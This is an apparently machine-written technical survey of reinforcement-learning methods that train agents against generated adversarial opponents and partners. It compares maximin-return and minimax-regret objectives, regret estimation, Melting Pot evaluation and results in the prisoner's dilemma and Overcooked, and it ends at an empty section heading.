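# Training agents against learned adversarial opponents, and whether the robustness carries over to unseen agents

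## Agents, opponents and the training loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and learns by trial and error to collect more of them. When several agents share an environment, much of what each has to learn concerns the others. An agent that trains only with familiar agents can come to depend on their habits, and may lose its skill when it meets an unfamiliar one. One remedy is to have a second process, the generator, keep producing or selecting opponents and partners that the agent handles badly, and to train the agent on those. The hope is that after many of them, the agent will have few weaknesses left for unseen agents to expose, though this depends largely on which unseen agents it meets.

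### Policies, returns and kinds of game

Researchers usually model the situation as a Markov game. At each time step every agent receives an observation and picks an action, the joint action moves the environment into a new state, and each agent gets a reward. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent turns what it has observed so far into probabilities over its actions. The return is the total reward an agent collects in one episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

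$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

In this report, the learner is the agent whose robustness is in question, and a co-player is any other agent in the game. (Depending on their tradition, papers call the learner the ego agent, the protagonist, the victim or the Cooperator.) $V(\pi, \sigma)$ is the expected return of a learner with policy $\pi$ when its co-player has policy $\sigma$. A best response to $\sigma$ is a policy $\pi$ that maximizes $V(\pi, \sigma)$. Nobody can compute one exactly in all but small games, so researchers usually approximate it by freezing $\sigma$ and training a new agent against it. This is an ordinary single-agent problem, because a frozen co-player is just part of the environment. However, *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for agents that must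 work with unfamiliar teammates, reports that training from scratch against a single teammate often underestimates the return a best response could reach.

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, the rewards add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss and the co-player is an opponent. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward and the co-player is a partner. The standard test case is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share the points for every dish they deliver. Most situations outside games have mixed motives (formally, they are general-sum). For example, fishermen who share a lake compete for the catch but have a common interest in not emptying it.

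### Why one opponent is not enough

Rock-paper-scissors contains the whole difficulty in nine numbers. Rows are the learner's move, columns the opponent's, and entries the learner's return.

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner trained against an opponent that always plays rock soon learns to play paper and earns +1 in every round, but it then loses every round to an opponent that plays scissors. If the learner instead trains against its own latest version, which is the simplest form of self-play, it switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, with each version beating the one before it. The policy that no opponent can beat in expectation plays each move a third of the time. Best-responding to the latest opponent never leads to this policy,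 because against any fixed move the even mixture earns 0 on average and the right counter-move earns 1.

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) worked out when simpler training suffices. In a transitive game, every agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$, and the result of a match is the difference $f(v) - f(w)$. The learner can then train against any opponent, because whatever improves it against one improves it against all. But if the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the rating difference, as in the Elo system for chess, the learner gains almost nothing from playing a weak opponent, because the slope of the curve is proportional to $p(1-p)$. At a 99% win rate, the slope is about a twenty-fifth of its value in an even match. Self-play avoids this problem by supplying opponents of the learner's own strength. It does not help in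 a cyclic game, where each agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game between parametrised agents is the sum of a transitive and a cyclic part, and observed that few games are purely one or the other.

The cyclic part also appears in richer games. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, small assembly programs called warriors run inside a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the rest. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average. In a second experiment, each new warrior had to defeat earlier champions. Lengthening that history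 from one champion to ten cut the number of rock-paper-scissors triples (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a) by 77% but did not eliminate them.

Games that look transitive can have the same structure. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated humanoid robots in a game where a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of episodes against a trained runner. A blocker trained specifically against that runner won 86%, without ever standing up. The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. This made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of episodes, but better against the one trained against it, which the runner now beat 99% of the time.

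Much of the field's history consists of attempts to solve this problem. Arthur Samuel's checkers program played against itself in the 1950s, and in 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play. Self-play later drove the backgammon program TD-Gammon and DeepMind's AlphaGo. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) counts both as implicit curricula, where a curriculum is an ordering of an agent's experience that speeds up or improves its learning. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) follows the development of self-play through fictitious self-play (2015), which brought Brown's averaging into reinforcement learning, to policy-space response oracles (2017), which store a population of policies and recompute how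 to mix them. In these methods the opponents are mostly by-products of the learner's own progress. Balduzzi and colleagues complained in 2019 that "generating useful opponents to train and evaluate against" was an under-studied task, and later work has built generators for that purpose.

### The generic loop

Whatever form the generator takes, training repeats four steps:

1. The generator proposes a co-player.
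2. The learner and the co-player play one or more episodes.
3. The learner updates its policy to do better with this co-player.
4. The generator updates so that its next proposal exposes a weakness the learner still has.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) apply these steps to the cooperative game Overcooked in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*. They first train a generative model on recordings of agents that cooperate competently. The model's decoder can turn a short list of numbers, a latent vector, into a partner's behaviour. The loop then starts with a random vector, which a small adversary network transforms. The decoder, whose weights stay frozen, converts the result into a partner. The partner plays once with a copy of itself and once with the learner. The difference between the two scores estimates regret, the gap between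 the return a best response would earn with that partner and the return the learner earned. The adversary is trained to widen this gap, while the learner is trained to narrow it. Since the learner can't affect how well the partner does with its own copy, it narrows the gap by raising its own return, which is step 3.

Methods differ in how they time the steps. Chaudhary and colleagues update both sides in every round. ROTATE, one of the algorithms in *JaxAHT*, alternates between producing a partner with which the current learner has high regret and training the learner against all the partners accumulated so far. In *Digital Red Queen*, each round's champion becomes an opponent for the next, so the two roles merge. Plain self-play also fits the scheme, with a generator that only copies the learner.

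Step 4 can also cause problems by working too well. If the learner earns no reward against any proposed co-player, it has nothing to learn from and training stalls.

### What the generator controls

Generators differ most in what they are free to set, the co-player parameters. From the narrowest control to the widest:

- Sampling probabilities over fixed policies. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, prepare a set of partners in advance. During training their generator only shifts probability towards the line-ups in which the learner does worst.
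- Preference weights. A co-player's behaviour follows from the rewards it trains on, so a few numbers can stand for a whole character. Villin and colleagues build their partners this way: one weight sets how much a partner cares about its own reward relative to the group's, another how heavily it counts losses. They choose these weights beforehand, for variety, and leave the adversarial part to the sampling.
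- A latent vector, as in the Overcooked loop above. The generator can reach partners that nobody recorded, but only ones the decoder can express.
- Program code. In Core War the language model rewrites a warrior's instructions, and an evolutionary search keeps the versions that fight best.
- All the weights of a neural network. The blocker of Gleave and colleagues is a policy network trained from scratch, free to adopt any behaviour the simulated body allows.

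A generator may choose the environment as well as the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that selects opponents and environments in pairs because an opponent may be difficult only on certain maps. The pair with the highest regret is not necessarily the opponent and map that are each hardest on average.

A generator with more control over the opponent can expose more of the learner's weaknesses, including stranger ones. A generator that only reweights a fixed set of opponents is limited to the behaviours in that set, whereas one that can adjust every parameter of the opponent's policy can produce an opponent that beats a trained runner by lying on the ground in a contorted position. In a cooperative game, the same freedom lets it produce partners that deliberately wreck the shared task, which is known as self-sabotage.

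### Four grades of unseen co-player

Papers claim success with "unseen" or "novel" agents in at least four senses, and success in one does not carry over to the next.

The mildest test with unseen agents changes only the random seed. Researchers run the same training method several times from different random starting points and pair agents from different runs. The average score of these pairs is called the cross-play score, and the average score of agents paired with their own training partners is called the self-play score. A large gap between the two means that each run has settled on conventions that agents from other runs don't share. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, defend the test as a filter that takes little effort to run, because agents that cannot coordinate with another run of their own method are unlikely to coordinate with anything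 else, let alone with people. Passing the test proves little about how well agents will coordinate with other partners.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether cross-play between seeds can stand in for cross-play between separate implementations of the same method. They trained 22 variants of one method, changing details that independent programmers might well choose differently, and kept the 11 that played competently with their own partners. Pairs from the same variant averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different variants 4.85, a difference well within the noise. Seeds therefore appear to be a fair proxy, at least for the one method and one game they tried.

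The next kind of unseen agent comes from a different method than the learner. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, a 2023 paper, calls this case inter-algorithm cross-play, and the case where both agents come from the same method intra-algorithm cross-play. Agents from different methods can vary widely. The test teammates in *JaxAHT* include agents trained with four algorithms and agents that follow hand-written rules. In a food-gathering game, for instance, one kind of teammate grabs greedily and another waits for its partner. A low score with such a teammate may only mean that no agent could do well with it. The library therefore divides the learner's return by the best return that any trained agent reached with the same teammate. If that best return is itself too low, the resulting score overstates the learner's performance.

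The third grade is a human. Many of these agents are meant to partner with people, but people are expensive to recruit, so researchers often substitute policies trained to imitate recorded human play. *JaxAHT* supplies such policies for Overcooked and for food gathering, the latter trained on 1,299 newly collected games by 180 participants. An imitation is still a fixed program, so a good result with one belongs to the second grade. Chaudhary and colleagues, however, tested their agent with live players who were new to it.

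The last grade is a fresh adversary, an opponent trained against the finished, frozen learner solely to beat it. An opponent that is merely unfamiliar is a much weaker test. In the blocking game of Gleave and colleagues, blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of episodes, although the runner had never trained against anything like them. An adversary trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner won 86%. Further training against that adversary protected the runner from it, but a second run of the attack found another that won. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found the same pattern in Go, where some defences stopped the known attacks but none withstood newly trained adversaries. This grade is harder to apply in cooperative games, because a partner trained to ruin the shared score can usually do so whatever the learner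 does.

### The Melting Pot protocol

A common held-out test for the second grade is Melting Pot, which DeepMind researchers introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). It separates a game into two components. The substrate is the physical part, which includes the map, the objects and the rules. The background population is a set of policies that the organisers train in advance and keep hidden. Together they make a test scenario. Developers may train on the substrate as much as they like and by any method, but never with the background population.

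At test time the developers' agents, the focal players, fill some of the seats and background players fill the others. Nobody learns any further. The score is the focal per-capita return, the mean return of the $m$ focal players alone:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i\ \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Counting everyone would make the measure useless in zero-sum games, where the total is always zero.

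Leibo and colleagues motivate the different mixes of players with the example of a self-driving car maker that cannot know what share of the traffic will be its own cars. In resident mode, the focal players are the majority and must cope with a few unfamiliar players. In visitor mode, they are the minority and must adapt to existing conventions. A third mode, universalisation, uses copies of one policy for every player, which makes it possible to identify agents that do well only when others do the unrewarding work. In the first tests, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust with unfamiliar players than agents trained to maximise their own reward, a difference that was not visible in the training scores.

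*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger version of the suite, with more than 250 scenarios, up from about 80, on over 50 substrates. The organisers still fix the co-players' policies before the learner exists, so none of them searches for that learner's particular faults, and a high score is weak evidence of how the learner would do against new adversaries. The average can also hide a single disastrous pairing, so Villin and colleagues, who use the protocol in their own experiments, report the learner's lowest return and largest regret over the test scenarios alongside the mean.

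## Worst-case objectives based on return and on regret

Worst-case objectives score a policy by its worst pairing instead of its average. Two are in common use, and they can recommend quite different behaviour. The simpler one, maximin return, makes the learner's lowest return over a set $\Sigma$ of co-players as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} V(\pi, \sigma)$$

The other works with regret, which in the same notation is

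$$R(\pi, \sigma) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \sigma) - V(\pi, \sigma)$$

Minimax regret makes the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\sigma \in \Sigma} R(\pi, \sigma)$$

Both rules are older than reinforcement learning. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces them to the theory of decisions under ignorance, which covers choices where the possibilities can't be assigned probabilities. Abraham Wald proposed maximin, and Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret. Training on conditions drawn uniformly at random follows another rule from that theory, Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one of them.

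### A worked example

Suppose the learner has two actions, A and B, and plays A with probability $p$. It may face any of three opponents and cannot tell them apart.

| | return for A | return for B | expected return | regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opponent 1 | 0 | 0 | $0$ | $0$ |
| opponent 2 | 10 | 4 | $4 + 6p$ | $6 - 6p$ |
| opponent 3 | 0 | 6 | $6 - 6p$ | $6p$ |

With opponent 1 in the set, the lowest return is 0 for every $p$, so all policies tie under maximin return. A generator that searches for the lowest return can propose opponent 1 indefinitely, and the learner can learn nothing from it. Without opponent 1, the lowest return is the smaller of $4 + 6p$ and $6 - 6p$. It is highest at $p = 1/6$, where the two are equal and the learner is guaranteed a return of at least 5.

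Minimax regret instead minimizes the larger of $6 - 6p$ and $6p$. The minimum is 3, at $p = 1/2$. Opponent 1 doesn't affect the result, because even a best response earns nothing against it and the regret is always 0.

The maximin policy earns 5 against each of opponents 2 and 3, while the minimax-regret policy earns 7 against opponent 2 and 3 against opponent 3, so neither policy is simply better. If the two opponents are equally common, both policies average 5, as does every other choice of $p$.

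The objectives differ in how they treat opponents that give high returns whatever the learner does. If opponent 2 gave 100 more points for either action, the maximin-return policy would no longer depend on opponent 2 and would always play B, which guarantees 6 points. The minimax-regret policy would stay the same, because the bonus raises the learner's return and the best response's return by the same amount.

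Removing hopeless opponents does not fully fix maximin return either. Suppose the agent now earns 0.1 for playing B against opponent 1, and still nothing for A. The agent then has something to learn against opponent 1, but the maximin policy always plays B, giving up 6 points against opponent 2 to gain 0.1 against opponent 1. The minimax regret policy stays at $p = 1/2$, because regret against opponent 1 cannot exceed 0.1.

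Dennis and colleagues proved a more general result in favour of regret. The result assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that the gap in return between the two is wider than the spread within either, and that some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Under these assumptions, minimax regret selects such a policy, whereas maximin return and uniform sampling may not.

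### Estimating regret without a best response

Regret is hard to compute because it depends on the return of a best response, which researchers can usually only approximate. Most work on estimating regret comes from unsupervised environment design, where the generator builds levels, such as mazes, instead of co-players. The same methods work for frozen co-players.

PAIRED (Dennis et al.) trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the learner. The generator builds a level and both agents attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the learner's average return. The generator and the antagonist both train to widen this gap, and the learner trains to narrow it. The generator gets no reward for a maze with no route to the goal, because the antagonist fails there too. If the agents' reward includes a bonus for speed, the generator's reward is highest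 for the easiest maze that the learner still cannot solve, so difficulty rises with the learner's skill.

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a generator that minimised the learner's return. On a hand-designed labyrinth that no agent had trained on, PAIRED's learner reached the goal in 40% of trials. The learner trained against the return-minimiser reached it in 10%, and one trained on random mazes never did. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The return-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training once the researchers lifted the limit on its strength.

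PAIRED guarantees that the learner's policy is a minimax-regret policy only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its policy alone, and only if the antagonist and generator also cannot gain by changing theirs together. Training may never reach that state. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a training failure in a car-racing game. The generator found tracks on which the antagonist beat the learner early on, and the learner never caught up. The tracks became steadily simpler, but after five million steps the learner still could not drive round a plain loop that the antagonist handled easily.

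In mazes, the generator instead settled on a narrow range of designs. Mediratta and colleagues added a bonus for randomness in all the agents' choices and had the learner imitate the antagonist. Together, these changes raised the average success rate on twelve test mazes from 24% to 59%, but imitation alone lowered it to 18%.

A more direct approach is to train a separate best response to each co-player in advance. This requires a fixed list of co-players, and the compute needed grows with the length of the list. In cooperative games, the partner's score with a copy of itself can replace the best response's score and takes less compute to obtain, as in the Overcooked loop of Chaudhary and colleagues. The regret estimate is then the partner's self-play score minus its cross-play score with the agent.

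None of the three stand-ins (an antagonist, a trained best response or a copy of the partner) can earn more on average than a true best response, so apart from sampling noise, their estimates of regret are either right or too low. The estimate is furthest below the true regret when the stand-in plays badly, for example when a partner and its copy both keep trying to do the same job in the kitchen. The generator may then pass over a co-player with whom the learner could improve a great deal.

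Some methods use the learner's own records instead of a stand-in. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes two such scores. Both use the learner's value function, a network that predicts the return from any point in an episode. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which outcomes exceed these predictions. Maximum Monte Carlo is the highest return the learner has achieved on a level minus the predicted return.

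*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked both scores on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, sorted by how often the learner succeeded. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was so noisy that it ranked levels the learner had already mastered alongside levels it could still learn from. Much of the training therefore went to levels the learner could already solve. True regret worked well where the researchers could compute it, so the problem was that the scores estimated regret poorly.

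Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, offer an explanation. Positive value loss is high when the learner does better than expected, which is the wrong signal for a hard level, and maximum Monte Carlo gives no signal without at least one good attempt. Their replacement takes the highest value predicted at any point in an episode, counting rewards already collected, and subtracts what the learner went on to achieve. In their experiments, this measure found harder levels and trained better agents. But an overoptimistic value function can give an impossible level a high score, so they set the score to zero for any level the learner has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels until the learner first solves them by luck.

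Regret estimates can also become outdated if co-players change during training. In ordinary self-play, a stored regret score was measured against an earlier version of the opponent. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by storing frozen past versions of the learner as opponents and keeping a separate list of high-regret environments for each.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

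Even with perfect regret estimates, the generator can choose opponents that don't help the learner improve. In the worked example, a learner that cannot distinguish opponents 2 and 3 can never get its largest regret below 3. Suppose there is also a fourth opponent, which the learner can immediately recognise and against which A earns a reward of 2 and B earns 0. Always playing B against this opponent gives a regret of only 2. A generator that maximises regret will therefore keep proposing opponents 2 and 3, where no improvement is possible, and the learner will never train against the fourth, where it could improve at once.

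*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem regret stagnation. In its example, a corridor ends in a fork, with a goal hidden on the left or the right. The right guess earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1, so even the best possible policy has a regret of 1. Ordinary mazes in the same training set give a reward of at most 0.9, and their regret is also at most 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore ends up proposing only forks, and the learner may never learn to solve a maze.

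A game with 64 levers, only one of which pays, demonstrates the effect. In some rounds the learner can see which lever pays. In the others it has to guess, for ten times the stakes. With access to exact regret values, the generator chose guessing rounds almost exclusively. The trained learner did as well as chance allows in those rounds, succeeding about once in 64 tries. It also failed when it could see the correct lever, yet its policy was still optimal under minimax regret.

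Their remedy, ReMiDi, solves a series of games:

1. The generator and learner play the minimax-regret game until it settles.
2. The learner's behaviour is then fixed for every history that can occur in the levels the generator chose.
3. The generator loses access to those levels, and the two play again over the ones that remain.

Beukman and colleagues proved that, if each game reaches equilibrium, these refinements never raise the overall worst regret, and each one either lowers the largest regret among the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged. In the lever game, the refined learner was always right when the answer was visible and guessed as well as before when it was hidden. On a simulated four-legged robot, the refined method scored 257, compared with −50 for ordinary regret-based training.

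The method requires knowing which histories can occur in which levels, and this information is rarely available outside small test problems. The researchers also built their experiments to contain irreducible regret, which they acknowledge had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to existing estimates of regret, which are too inaccurate for the generator to target levels with irreducible regret. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

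Rutherford and colleagues later replaced regret with learnability, $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the learner's success rate on a level. Learnability is zero for levels the learner always or never solves, and highest at a success rate of one half. In their tests it beat the usual regret estimates, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted it for that reason. It would rightly rank the guessing rounds of the lever game low, since $q = 1/64$ gives about 0.015. But a learner that guesses at the fork succeeds half the time, so the fork gets the highest possible score even though there is nothing left to learn.

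In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) changed the generator instead. Their generator only sets sampling probabilities over a finite list of levels, receives a bonus for spreading probability across them, and learns much faster than the learner. They proved that under these conditions training reaches a point where neither the generator nor the learner can improve noticeably by a small adjustment. Earlier guarantees applied only if training reached an equilibrium, which PAIRED's pair of neural networks may never do.

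The spreading bonus also keeps low-regret levels in training. Beukman and colleagues had already argued that this helps but does not remove the inefficiency, because the generator still favours levels where the agent cannot improve. The convergence proof covers regret and return but not learnability. Monette and colleagues relaxed some of its assumptions in their experiments because agents trained better without them.

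### An adversarial prior over partners

Villin and colleagues apply both objectives to cooperative partners and work out what they guarantee. Their generator controls a prior $\beta$, a set of probabilities over scenarios. The scenarios mix partners with copies of the learner, as in Melting Pot, and in one of them the copies fill every seat. The learner's return under a prior is the weighted average

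$$V(\pi, \beta) = \sum_{\sigma} \beta(\sigma)\, V(\pi, \sigma),$$

where $V(\pi, \sigma)$ is the mean return of the learner's copies in scenario $\sigma$. The generator looks for the prior that makes this average lowest or, in the regret version, makes average regret highest.

A weighted average is never below its smallest term, so the worst prior for a given policy is no worse than the worst single scenario. The prior is useful for another reason: it gives the game a value. This means that the best return the learner can guarantee is the same whether it commits to a policy first or the generator commits to a prior first. The proof, which Villin and colleagues take from earlier work by Kleine Buening and others on uncertain environments, has four steps:

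1. A game with finitely many states, actions and time steps has finitely many deterministic policies.
2. Any randomised policy is equivalent to drawing one of these at random before play begins.
3. The expected return is then linear in the learner's probabilities and linear in the prior's.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that any game of this form has a value.

Step 3 holds when the learner controls one player, but it can fail when several copies of the learner randomise independently. Suppose two copies earn a reward only if they choose different actions. Under any deterministic policy, both copies choose the same action and score zero, but if each copy tosses a coin to choose between two actions, they succeed half the time. No average over deterministic policies can match that success rate, so the proof as written does not cover scenarios with several copies.

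A policy that solves the game earns at least the game's value under every prior on the training scenarios. A policy that is only a best response to the worst prior can earn less under other priors. In the worked example without opponent 1, the worst prior picks opponents 2 and 3 with equal probability. Every $p$ earns 5 against this mixture, so always playing A is a best response, even though it earns 0 against opponent 3.

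Villin and colleagues use gradient descent-ascent, in which the learner and the generator take small steps that push the objective in opposite directions. The learner adjusts its policy to raise its average return under the current prior. The generator lowers the probability of scenarios where the learner earns a high return relative to the others and raises the rest. In the regret version, it raises the probability of scenarios with high regret. After each step, the algorithm rescales the prior into valid probabilities. The method is proven to converge when the learner fills one seat. When copies of the learner fill several seats, the researchers let the extra seats use slightly older versions of the policy, which makes them behave more like fixed partners.

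They also assume that in every scenario at least two policies earn different returns, which rules out partners like opponent 1. This assumption is weak, because an opponent against which B gets a return of 0.1 and A gets 0 satisfies it and can still dominate the maximin solution.

### How far the guarantee extends to new partners

The game's value protects the learner only in training scenarios. To extend it, Villin and colleagues measure how far apart two partners are. In a given situation, they add up the absolute differences between the partners' action probabilities. The distance is the largest such total over all situations. A training set $\Sigma$ is an $\varepsilon$-net for a larger set $S$ if every scenario in $S$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some training scenario. If $\pi^*$ is the maximin solution on $\Sigma$, the game lasts $T$ steps, and no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size,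 then

$$\min_{\sigma \in S} V(\pi^*, \sigma) \;>\; \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} V(\pi, \sigma) \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon T^2 r_{\max}}{2}.$$

The loss grows with the square of the horizon because a difference at one step also affects later rewards. A slightly different partner changes the current reward by at most $\varepsilon r_{\max}$. It also changes which state comes next, which can lower the return over the remaining $k$ steps by up to another $\varepsilon k r_{\max}$. Summing over the episode gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2 r_{\max}/2$. The published proof is off by one step, and the corrected sum has $T(T+1)$ in place of $T^2$. The loss is twice as large for regret because the best response's return can change as well as the learner's.

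The bound thus requires that, for every partner the learner might meet, the training set contain one that acts almost identically in every situation. This condition is severe because two deterministic partners that act differently in just one situation, even one that never arises in play, are a distance of 2 apart. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 or below, no single training partner can cover both. Nobody can check the condition for neural-network partners that act on images, let alone for people.

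Long horizons make the bound uninformative. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no return can exceed $T r_{\max}$, and the loss is smaller than that only if $\varepsilon$ is below $2/T$. For the bound to be informative in an episode of 1,000 steps, the probabilities must differ by a total of less than 0.002 in every situation. The same loss term applies to every policy, but the maximin policy starts from the highest worst-case return on the training set.

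### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested their method in a game small enough for exact calculation. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of three rounds. Both score 4 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. The learner trained with nine hand-written partners, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The researchers then tested the learner with 512 randomised partners, each within $\varepsilon = 0.5$ of a training partner.

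For comparison, they trained agents on a uniform mixture of the same scenarios, on past versions of the learner (fictitious play), and on current copies of it (self-play).

| | training: average return | training: lowest return | training: largest regret | test: average return | test: lowest return | test: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximin return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
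| minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| uniform mixture | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
| self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

With the training partners, each of the first three agents scored best on the measure it had trained for. With new partners, the two worst-case agents still scored best on their own measures, but the maximin agent overtook the uniform-mixture agent for the best average. The likely reason is that, at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a test partner derived from the pure defector may cooperate up to a quarter of the time, which benefits a learner that mostly defects.

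The theoretical bound is too loose to explain this stability. With $T = 3$, $r_{\max} = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it allows a loss of 11.25, which reduces the maximin agent's guaranteed return from 3 to something above −8.25. Returns in this game are never below 0, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.13.

The maximin agent had not learned how to respond to a cooperator. A player can earn at most 3 against a pure defector, and only by defecting in every round. The generator therefore concentrated on scenarios in which the other player defects, and the learner got no practice at situations that begin with cooperation. This resembles regret stagnation, except that the generator gets stuck on scenarios with low return rather than high regret. Without lowering its worst-case return, a learner could defect in the first round, keep defecting against a defector,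 and still learn a good reply to anyone who opens with cooperation, but maximin return gives it no reason to prefer this policy.

In this game, such a policy cannot also have a lower worst-case regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that it could. A policy that earns the full 3 against a defector also defects throughout against its own copy, because it sees the same moves. It earns 3 there too, while two cooperating copies would earn 12, which gives the regret of 9 in the table. A learner can reduce its regret only by accepting a lower worst-case return.

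### Results in the cooking game

The second test used Melting Pot's version of Overcooked, with two kitchen layouts and image observations. Each player received 20 points for every soup. For the training set, Villin and colleagues trained ten partners with varied preferences. They produced the test partners the same way with a different random seed, and also ran the standard Melting Pot scenarios. Every learner trained for 40 million steps. Each cell gives average return / lowest return / largest regret, averaged over three runs.

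| | training partners | test partners | Melting Pot partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximin return | 267 / 225 / 266 | 196 / 66 / 266 | 274 / 225 / 118 |
| minimax regret | 232 / 144 / 231 | 172 / 65 / 248 | 207 / 149 / 187 |
| uniform mixture | 210 / 97 / 358 | 151 / 34 / 327 | 172 / 106 / 228 |
| fictitious play | 130 / 0 / 484 | 152 / 17 / 370 | 122 / 41 / 295 |
| self-play | 125 / 16 / 461 | 117 / 7 / 368 | 101 / 29 / 293 |

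Both worst-case agents did better with unfamiliar partners than the agent trained on a uniform mixture, and far better than agents trained only with versions of themselves. The agents in the original Melting Pot report averaged between 79 and 102 on the same scenarios after a billion steps, but they were trained in a different set-up, without these partners.

The robustness still carried over unevenly to new partners. The maximin agent's lowest return fell from 225 with training partners to 66 with test partners, even though the same procedure produced both groups. The ten training partners evidently left out much of the variety that this procedure can produce. The Melting Pot partners, which other researchers had made, caused no such drop, so partners made by another method are not necessarily harder to work with.

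Part of the worst-case objectives' advantage may come from faster learning, and a longer training run might shrink it. An optimal policy for a uniform mixture has the highest possible average over the training scenarios, yet the maximin agent's average was 57 points higher than the uniform-mixture agent's, so the uniform-mixture agent had not finished learning. In one layout, it still scored close to zero in at least one scenario. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting prior works like a curriculum by directing practice to neglected scenarios.

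Maximin return also beat minimax regret on both average return and lowest return, though not always by a meaningful margin. With the test partners, the lowest returns were practically equal, and the difference in largest regret was within the noise. The gap was clear with the Melting Pot partners, where the maximin agent also had lower regret. Villin and colleagues suspect their regret estimates were too rough. They trained each best response for 10 million steps, a quarter as many as the learner. If a best response is undertrained in a difficult scenario, the estimated regret is too small, and the generator moves practice away from the scenarios where the learner needs it most.

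The choice of partners probably favoured maximin return too. The researchers picked preferences that produced cooperative partners, so the training set contained no partner like opponent 1, and the main advantage of regret had no effect. They also had the generator pick a random scenario 5% of the time, so the learner kept training with partners outside the worst case. Regret's advantage should matter more with a generator that creates new partners instead of reweighting ten reasonable ones, since it is much more likely to produce one that nobody can work with.

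## Opponents produced by training a neural network against the learner

The simplest way to generate difficult opponents is to train a second neural network, the adversary, which receives reward $-r_t$ whenever the learner receives $r_t$. Both networks improve by ordinary reinforcement learning. This is the maximin-return objective, where $\Sigma$ is the very large set of policies the adversary's network can express. The method needs no best response or regret estimate, whereas PAIRED has to train a third network. But it has the weaknesses of maximin return, and it also makes learning harder because each network keeps changing the task the other is learning.

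### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

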